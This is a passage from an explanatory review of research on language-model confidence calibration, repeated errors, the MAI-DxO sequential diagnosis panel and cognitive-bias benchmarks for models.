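Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They trained another copy with the ordinary reward, then tested both copies on the same kind of question and on six other question sets. They also trained and tested models on mathematics.

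| | Accuracy: ordinary | With Brier score | ECE: ordinary | With Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

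The model's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When sampled repeatedly on these questions, the model also tended to give high confidence to several incompatible answers, so that their combined confidence exceeded 100%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69 on familiar questions and 0.68 on unfamiliar ones, so many errors still received high confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward but adds a second confidence rating from the reasoning process.

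### What models learn about their own accuracy

Calibration is weaker on unfamiliar questions, which makes it unclear what such training teaches. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to choose the right option in multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. The training left them unable to answer questions, so each trained copy was used only to predict how likely the original was to choose correctly.

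A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_j$, it is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Three invented cases with four options show the difference:

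| Probability of right option | Probabilities of wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first model knows the answer and the second has a firm misconception, but their consistency is identical.

The models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy before training (0.04), but after training the correlation averaged 0.73 on new topics. Part of this rise may be due to how confidence was measured, because the researchers used a probe to read the trained models' confidence instead of asking for a percentage.

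However, the probe sometimes tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical subjects and tested on others, such as ophthalmology, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Its predictions were far too high on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its accuracy on many of these questions was near zero, but it never predicted less than 25%, the score for random guessing. In arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy.

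Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the test questions were from the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a single digit, and the training had included harder multiplications and easy additions. When models trained on arithmetic judged themselves on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Predictions for individual questions also came closer to consistency the further the question was from the training data.

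The models learned to track consistency early in training. Later they learned how accurate they were on particular training questions, but this knowledge carried over only to similar questions. When the researchers placed the probe halfway through the network instead of at the end, it still tracked consistency but lost most of its advantage in tracking accuracy. The probe therefore doesn't detect consistency only from the finished answer in the last layer.

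A model can detect how concentrated its probabilities are on any question, but to learn that it is often wrong about ophthalmology, it needs its results on ophthalmology or a closely related subject. Consistency is a useful substitute for those results because a competent model is usually right when it consistently favours one option. It fails when training has given the model a false belief as firm as its true ones. Yax and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect such errors on their own, but their experiment does not prove this because it covered only direct answers from small models. A long chain of thought might reveal a contradiction that a model misses when it answers immediately.

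### Errors that every sample repeats

Asking a model the same question several times is a popular way to check its answer, and it catches some errors. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes ten weeks in which the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, so a user who asked again could have noticed a problem. The chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, which a consistency check would miss if the chatbot gave the same outdated answer each time.

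Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, counted such cases on 100 trivia questions by comparing each answer with three more samples. All three samples supported four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other model's eight. These numbers are very small, but they fit Huang and colleagues' much larger result, in which assistants usually repeated the same false name.

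*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that repeat in every sample stay about as common or become more common. If this continues, comparing samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The paper tested four types of error detector, and all struggled with the repeated errors.

Stated confidence might reveal some of these errors, but the evidence conflicts. In Meyer and colleagues' test, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, much better than agreement between samples (0.765 and 0.790). By contrast, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for four families of open models, which means they were usually more confident in their fabrications than in their correct answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old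 Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging authors' ages. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.12), and the correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. Judging age is an unusual task, but together these results suggest that nobody can assume stated confidence is informative without testing it on the kind of question at hand.

### Weighing an answer against its rivals

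A model that assigns one answer a 95% probability should assign all the others combined at most 5%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this rule to detect overconfidence. They suspected that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is given. For example, it might assign 60% to the claim that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990.

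Their method, DINCO, has the model generate plausible alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rate each one in a separate prompt. If the model saw them all together, it could make the ratings add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the problem. The method then divides the rating of the original answer, $f(c_0)$, by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_i w_i f(c_i)\right)}$$

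The weights $w_i$ come from a small separate model that checks whether each distractor contradicts the answer and whether it repeats another distractor. Without them, a claim worded in two ways would count twice. DINCO's final score is the average of this normalised rating and the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer.

On 1,000 trivia questions, the total rating for ten candidate answers tended to be higher when Qwen3-8B's answer was wrong, as the researchers had expected. The next table compares DINCO with other methods. The plain rating is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

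| | ECE: plain rating | Repeated samples | DINCO | AUC: plain rating | Repeated samples | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, hard facts | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard facts | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

On the trivia questions, DINCO with five samples and five distractors outperformed 100 repeated samples. However, DINCO depends on token probabilities. A version for systems that return only text had an AUC of 0.605 with GPT-4.1, lower than repeated sampling.

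DINCO's ability to catch an error that every sample repeats depends on how the model rates the alternatives. Suppose that, for the obscure painter from the start, a model writes 1871 in every sample although the true year is 1874. If it rates 1871 at 95% but also rates 1874 and 1868 at 90% each, the normalised rating is 0.95/2.75, or 0.35. Averaging this with the sample agreement of 1.0 gives 0.67, which is lower but still too high. If the model instead rates both alternatives at 2%, the total is 0.99 and the normalised rating stays at 0.95. The final score is then 0.98, the same as for a well-known fact.

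The method therefore helps when a model repeats a guess, but not when it holds a firm misconception. Wang and Stengel-Eskin themselves expected firm misconceptions to look the same as correct answers in the total rating. *CaliDist* (2026) also uses distractors, measuring how stable an answer is when they are present, but a firmly held wrong answer could also be stable.

Catching these errors probably requires information from outside the model. *Too Consistent to Detect* added a second language model's internal activity to the detector's input, because different models often repeat different errors. Detection improved considerably in all three model families tested. A second model would have helped when Kimi K2.5 confidently described a seahorse emoji that four other models said did not exist, but not in the first car-wash test, where all four assistants recommended walking.

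## Keeping several diagnoses open in medical cases

In medicine, outside information can also come from the patient, because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can ask another question or order a test. Premature closure happens when a doctor finds a disease that fits and stops considering others. For example, burning chest pain after a heavy meal is often acid reflux, but some heart attacks feel much the same. A doctor who stops at reflux will not order the heart tracing that could show the difference.

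The usual safeguard is a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, normally with the most likely or most dangerous at the top. Doctors use the list to keep track of what is still possible and to choose tests that separate one disease from another. The list helps little if the doctor tests only for the disease at the top.

### Whether models close too early

Language models seem to be worse at writing this list than at naming the right disease in the end. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that result from a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. The study scores each model in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, and combines the scores into the area of a polygon. On a standard chart with five evenly spaced axes, that area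 as a share of the maximum is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + s_3 s_4 + s_4 s_5 + s_5 s_1\right)$$

where each $s$ is a score between 0 and 1. A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.3 in differential diagnosis would get 0.59, although its average is 0.78. One weak area therefore costs a model more than it would in an ordinary average.

M3 Global Research, apparently describing the same study, says the models settle on a diagnosis too early when several diseases are possible. A poor list of possible diagnoses is only indirect evidence of this, because a model may leave out a disease for lack of relevant knowledge, in which case a longer search would not help.

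*MedEinst* (2026) tests models for a more specific fault, the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution to a problem that needs a different one. Leading models did well on ordinary cases, but statistical shortcuts still misled them badly on altered ones. As with short distances in the car-wash question, a strong association seems to outweigh the detail that should change the answer. *MedEinst* does not show whether the same happens with rare diseases or patients with several conditions.

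Other evidence is more favourable to the models. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1 did better than physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. It describes such models as especially promising early in a patient's care, when information is limited. Premature closure is also most tempting at that stage.

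A model can do well on many medical benchmarks without having to decide when to stop looking for evidence. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that most benchmarks supply the symptoms, examination findings and test results together and ask for an answer. This can hide premature closure, because the model receives the decisive finding whether or not it would have looked for it.

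### Making the model ask for the evidence

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player, a model or a physician, starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, which is final.

A second model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. When the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, from which players could infer that they had departed from the workup in the published case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged only eight as potentially problematic.

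A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. In-house physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and mostly agreed with the model. The game also estimates each case's cost as $300 per visit plus typical US prices for the tests.

The team then built MAI-DxO, a system of prompts that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

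- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger is the devil's advocate, with the job of pointing out contrary evidence and proposing tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and blocks expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
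- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. Prompts that ask a model to look for counterexamples have a similar aim, but here the objection is a fixed part of every discussion.

### From one leading diagnosis to another

Nori and colleagues published a transcript of the panel working on a case that had appeared in the journal the same day, so the model could not have learned the answer in training. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and scans had shown thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

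The panel began with three rounds of five questions. These revealed, among other things, that her breathlessness had grown worse over two months, that she had a hormone disorder called central diabetes insipidus, and that the thickened tissue surrounded both kidneys and the aorta. The panel then ranked three diseases:

1. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder in which fibrous tissue builds up in and around organs
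2. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in bones and other tissues
3. Lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system

The panel ordered a blood test for IgG4, an antibody that is often high in IgG4-related disease, the leading diagnosis at that point. It also ordered routine blood tests and two measures of inflammation. Dr. Challenger said that bone damage would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, but that the IgG4 test was quicker and cheaper and should come first. The IgG4 level was normal, at 62 milligrams per decilitre. The panel then ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first, lymphoma second and IgG4-related disease third.

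Bayes' rule explains why one result can reorder the list without eliminating a disease. For each disease $D_i$ and a finding $E$,

$$P(D_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D_i)\,P(D_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid D_j)\,P(D_j)}$$

The transcript gives only the ranking, so the probabilities below are invented:

| | Before the test | Chance of a normal IgG4 level | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 30% | 0.15 | 25% |
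| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 45% |
| Lymphoma | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 30% |

The IgG4 test was useful because the expected result differs between the diseases. Both measures of inflammation were raised, but this did little to separate the three diseases because all of them can cause inflammation. The panel had chosen the IgG4 test because a high level would support the diagnosis it favoured. Klayman and Ha would call this a positive test, but the result still counted against the panel's hypothesis.

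Next the panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. Dr. Challenger noted that the biopsy might instead show lymphoma, and that the X-rays would help tell the two diseases apart. The biopsy showed histiocytes with the expected markers, the leg bones were abnormally dense on both sides, and the mutation was present. The panel diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease. A further prompt included the question "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" and a suggestion to look for more tests or alternatives. The panel kept its diagnosis, which was correct.

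This is how a differential diagnosis should work, but the game made the evidence unusually clear. The gatekeeper already had the right diagnosis when it made up the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-ray results. The mutation and the inflammation were in the original case. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a doctor may then have to choose between diseases on weaker evidence.

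### How much the panel adds to the model

A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the same cycle of questions, tests and revised hypotheses. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the main results. On the very hard journal cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

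The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. The comparison also says little about the panel, because most of the lead comes from the language model underneath. The Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, includes results for several models with and without the panel. The o3 figures here come from the preprint:

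| | Model alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Very hard cases** | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| **Emergency cases** | | |
| GPT-5.5 | about 85% | about 85% |

On very hard cases, GPT-5 alone was about 43 points ahead of the physicians with reference materials, and the panel added about four more. By this rough estimate, the panel accounts for less than a tenth of the lead. It also made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy on emergency cases.

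For o3, the gain of 3.3 points, about ten more cases out of 304, was not statistically significant. The panel helped o3 more clearly by cutting the cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735. In the preprint, accuracy rose significantly for all the other models except o4-mini, and weaker models tended to gain the most. Microsoft's researchers attribute the smaller gains of strong models to having less room for improvement near the maximum.

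GPT-5.5 does not fit that explanation well. It is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone on the hard cases, and it gained about 15 points from the panel. Ordering too few tests does not by itself explain the worse result, because GPT-5.5 cost slightly more alone than with the panel. The panel may correct a weakness in how GPT-5.5 investigates a case when given only a short prompt, but the accuracy figures do not show what that weakness is.

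### Whether the gain comes from open hypotheses

Nori and colleagues reviewed a variety of cases where o3 alone and o3 with the panel gave different diagnoses. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading hypothesis and switched to another, while o3 alone seemed to keep its first one.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When the panel took the case, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a poison in hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

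o3 was the most expensive model tested without the panel, so it generally kept ordering tests. According to Nori and colleagues, it chose tests that were reasonable for the diseases it already had in mind, not the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money. This is closer to confirmation bias than to premature closure, which usually means stopping an investigation too soon. Premature closure may better describe the weaker models, which considered fewer diseases and never ordered the tests that would have revealed the others, although these models may also have known less.

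The hand-sanitiser case also shows why it is hard to attribute the panel's gain to any one role. The useful step was considering poisoning at the start, before there was a leading diagnosis to challenge. Nori and colleagues don't report how often each role changed the outcome, and a reader who knows that one transcript comes from a panel with a devil's advocate may more readily notice the panel's changes of mind.

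The prompts for the panel and for the model alone differed in many ways. The plain prompt told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. The panel's instructions added a ranked list, rules for choosing tests, objections, attention to cost and quality checks. The published transcript also includes the extra prompt to reconsider. Any of these could raise accuracy. A longer prompt with the same medical advice but no roles would be a fairer comparison.

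Two variants of the system are relevant to the question, but neither settles it. The panel normally asks several questions or orders several tests together. In one variant, the team limited it to one at a time, so it could revise its list after every result. On the 56 most recent cases, this more frequent revision lowered the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991 but left accuracy unchanged at 83.9%. In the other variant, several panels worked on each case separately and a further panel chose among their diagnoses, which raised accuracy with o3 from 81.9% to 85.5%. Pooling parallel runs keeps one run's early mistake from deciding the result, but the final panel could also draw on more test results than any single run had.

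### The devil's advocate without a test

Nobody appears to have published a test of MAI-DxO without Dr. Challenger. Nori and colleagues did not run one, and Сизов's account of the *Science* study mentions none, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from arguing against the leading diagnosis. In the published transcript, Dr. Challenger raised relevant alternatives but did not change which test came next, and the leading disease moved down the list because of a blood result.

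An assigned objector may not always help. One model plays all five roles, so if it consistently gets a fact about a disease wrong, its devil's advocate probably does too. A model can also give too much weight to objections, as Gemma 3 12B did with the adviser's in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment, so a challenger that must object in every round could lead a panel to abandon a correct diagnosis. Dr. Challenger has one advantage over that adviser, because it can propose a test to settle the disagreement.

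The choice of cases may also favour a panel that looks beyond the obvious diagnosis. The journal selects cases partly because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients in the preprint was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. On emergency cases, where a first impression is presumably right more often, the panel barely improved on GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 alone.

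A fair test would run the same model with and without Dr. Challenger, keep the other four roles, and use both misleading cases and cases in which the obvious diagnosis is right. Researchers could then count how often Dr. Challenger's objections replace a wrong leading diagnosis with the right one, and how often they do the reverse. Microsoft is starting a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will have a more natural mix of patients. It will compare the system's recommendations with those of the patients' doctors, which would show how useful the whole system is but not what Dr. Challenger contributes.

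## Whether these errors are biases in the human sense

A devil's advocate helps people who settle on an answer too early. Using one with a language model makes most sense if the model makes similar errors. Researchers disagree about how similar the errors are, and much of their evidence comes from large sets of tests adapted from experiments on people.

### What the test batteries measure

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill them in for 200 management scenarios, which gave 30,000 tests. Each test has a neutral control version and a treatment version, which adds a detail that should not matter. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses how much of a budget to spend on a promotion. The treatment version adds an earlier question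 about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

The score usually has this form:

$$m = k\,\frac{a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{treatment}}}{\max(a_{\text{control}},\, a_{\text{treatment}})}$$

Here $a$ is the number of the chosen option, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. With $k = 1$, a model scores 0.5 if it moves from option 8 to option 4, but also if it moves from option 2 to option 1. A small shift at the low end of the scale can therefore look like a strong bias.

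Averaged over the models, 24 of the 30 biases were in the same direction as in humans, but only nine scored above 0.3 and twelve were within 0.1 of zero. The strongest was information bias (0.54), the habit of seeking information that cannot affect a decision. Status quo bias was clearly reversed (−0.42), meaning the models preferred change.

Averages can hide large differences between models. Confirmation bias averaged 0.15, but it was about 0.7 in three models and within 0.13 of zero in 14 others. Llama 3.1 scored 0.69 with 70 billion parameters and 0.03 with 405 billion.

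Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and the strength of its biases, measured regardless of direction. But random variation also raises this measure. A program that chose options at random scored 0.54, while the models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so noise could be hiding an effect of size.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) found an effect of model size in *The Bias is in the Details*. They tested 45 models for eight biases, using 27,500 prompts expanded from 220 handwritten scenarios. On average, 43% of the answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) were free of the tested bias. The share rose to 69% at 32 billion parameters and stayed there at 72 billion.

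They also wrote each prompt at five levels of detail. More detail raised average resistance to availability bias (judging an event likely because it comes to mind easily) from 72% to 87%. But it lowered resistance to overattribution (blaming someone's character instead of the situation) from 67% to as little as 52%.

Confirmation bias was the weakest of the eight biases in this battery. That doesn't contradict the number game results, because the battery's multiple-choice questions don't test how a model looks for evidence.

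Representativeness, or judging by resemblance to a stereotype, was the strongest, but some of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased are reasonable. In one of their examples, one of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist, and one wears overalls while the other wears a dress shirt. They count it as bias to guess that the person in the shirt is the therapist, although clothes are evidence of someone's job. Their score also involves no comparison with a neutral version of the question, so it cannot separate the effect of the misleading detail from other influences on the model's answer.

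### Opposite results from the same tests

The 30 scenarios in which Kraishan found only anchoring in the human direction came from Malberg and colleagues' tests, but the seven models were newer. The two sets of averages are not on quite the same scale, because Kraishan divides by the length of the answer scale:

| Bias | Tendency in people | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Staying close to a number seen earlier | 0.39 | 0.16 |
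| Framing | Answering differently when only the wording changes | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Weighing losses more than equal gains | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | Favouring support for a current belief | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | Overrating what comes to mind easily | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation | Persisting because of earlier investment | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Kraishan suggests that newer training may have pushed the models past neutrality, but a sign difference between formulas is a simpler possible explanation. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan does the reverse, and both multiply the result by the benchmark's $k$. If Kraishan used $k$ unchanged, a human-like shift would come out negative. Anchoring could be an exception because the benchmark's full formula can measure distance from a reference value, such as the anchor.

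Kraishan does state that positive scores mean a bias in the human direction, and having only five tests per bias could also explain some of the differences. But until someone rescores the answers, the reversals are weak evidence that models differ from people.

### Human text or training statistics

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke et al., 2025) offers one explanation for human-like errors, arguing that models inherit people's mental shortcuts from human writing. It compares a model to fast human intuition without the slower reasoning that can correct it.

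*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) instead emphasises the training process. Models learn statistical correlations, and training on people's ratings then makes their output more persuasive. An error produced this way could look like human overconfidence even if no human had ever made it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or finetuning has more influence on a model's biases. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of example instructions and responses. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds, then scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

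The models' biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. The average distance between bias profiles was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

The differences in distance are modest, and later training clearly has some effect. OLMo had no measurable tendency to let beliefs affect its judgment of invalid arguments before instruction training, but scored 0.53 on that measure afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out or adjusts.

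The experiment does not show that human errors in the text are the source. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, and pretraining also teaches a model which words are common. To isolate the effect of human errors, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without them. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot rule out an effect of rewards. Post-training does affect confidence, since assistants made many more confident errors than their base models did.

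### Similar limits, similar shortcuts

People and models could also make similar errors because they face similar limits, even if their underlying mechanisms differ. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that both process information in sequence, with limited access to what comes later, and that removing the resulting biases exactly would take too much computation.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments break the rules of probability in ways similar to people's. They draw a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. In this model, a person imagines $N$ cases, counts the $S$ cases in which an event happens, and moves the result towards 50% to allow for the small sample:

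$$\hat P = \frac{S + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

Suppose $N$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1. Rain happens in five of the imagined cases, two with wind and three without. The person estimates 6/12 for rain, 3/12 for rain with wind and 4/12 for rain without wind. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 7/12 because each estimate includes a sensible correction for a small sample.

More reasoning did not reliably help in Kraishan's study, whether the scores were positive or negative. It should have helped if limited processing were the main cause. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that their persistent inconsistencies were tied to particular questions and unrelated to the length of reasoning. This fits poorly with a general shortage of processing, but extra reasoning might not remove a limit that comes from reading text in order.

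### Memorised tests and changes in wording

Some findings may reflect the tests more than the models. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall questions from four widely used psychological questionnaires, score the responses, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. These questionnaires do not test reasoning biases, but the classic bias experiments are also widely published.

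In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models on famous probability puzzles and on disguised versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions.

One of these versions reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, which has no car behind it, and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two thirds of the time, but most people think it makes no difference.

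In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and opens an unchosen door that hides one of them. It turns out to be the ordinary one. This was certain if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, had a chance of one half if the contestant had picked the car, and was impossible otherwise. The probability that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is therefore

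$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 0} = \frac23$$

The contestant should not switch, but several models recommended switching, which is not the usual human mistake. As with the infertile rabbits, the models seem to have applied the famous puzzle's answer to a different puzzle. Memorisation can therefore hide a bias on a classic test and cause an error on an altered one. The drop in accuracy on the disguised puzzles is only a rough measure of memorisation, because those puzzles may also be harder and some models still recognised the originals.

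Models can also do well on new questions. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested five models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on new problems about base rates, which people often neglect. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, someone with a positive result has only an 8.3% chance of being ill. All five models came close to the right answers when the prompt set out the numbers clearly. But in a small follow-up with four problems written as stories, Qwen3-8B was off by an average of 30 percentage points.

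The format of the answer also affects how much anchoring is measured. Jhang scored how far estimates follow an irrelevant number, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). When the models had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 for GPT-OSS-120B. A single anchoring score therefore depends on both the model and how it was asked. The choice of questions can matter as much as their wording, as when paired scoring changed the ranking of models on questions like the car-wash one.

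### Metacognitive myopia

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) offers an account that does not depend on limited capacity. In psychology, metacognitive myopia means using large amounts of information well while paying little attention to its source or validity. Scholten and colleagues argue that models have this problem because they lack monitoring, which would detect unreliable information, and control, which would correct for it.

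They list five symptoms: relying on invalid sources, giving repeated information too much weight, neglecting base rates, deciding by frequency, and drawing wrong conclusions from grouped data. To illustrate repetition, they describe three collections of training text about military spending, which together contain four different arguments for raising it and six against. All three collections include the four arguments for, but only two of those against. The other four appear once each.

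Of the ten distinct arguments, four are for higher spending and six are against it, but counting every appearance gives 4 × 3 = 12 for and 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 against. A model that learns from every appearance would therefore lean towards higher spending.

This account could explain why longer reasoning often fails to reduce bias, since processing the same information for longer does not reveal that the information is unreliable. However, it is a theory, and parts of it look too strong. Models do some monitoring, since their internal confidence affects whether they abstain, and Jhang's results show that they can use base rates well. Their monitoring and control seem weak rather than absent.

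### Whether the words mislead

Some researchers object to describing these errors in human terms. A model computes false answers in the same way as true ones, so "hallucination" may suggest a disturbed mind when the process is only statistical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such terms encourage unfounded assumptions about a system's mentality. It cites work in which phrases such as "the model's reasoning" led even experts to overestimate what AI systems can do. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), an analysis of more than 200,000 research abstracts, found that human terms are becoming more common. It recommends keeping the human comparison but adding other ways of thinking about models.

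Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that "cognitive bias" need not imply cognition, since the term can mean an unexpected but systematic deviation from the best performance on a task. They also point out that a bias does not show that an ability is missing. People sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, but psychologists do not conclude that people cannot reason about probability.

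A description of behaviour can also predict errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Early and small language models often did the same. Someone who knows this illusion can predict that a model may miss other false assumptions in familiar questions, and test that prediction without deciding whether the model has a mind.

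Comparisons with humans can also suggest remedies, but each remedy needs its own test. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts designed to reduce bias in three models. The prompts made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options, but lowered accuracy on judgment tasks by 4.4%. Steering two of the models reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, but steering against judgment biases lowered the Qwen model's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.
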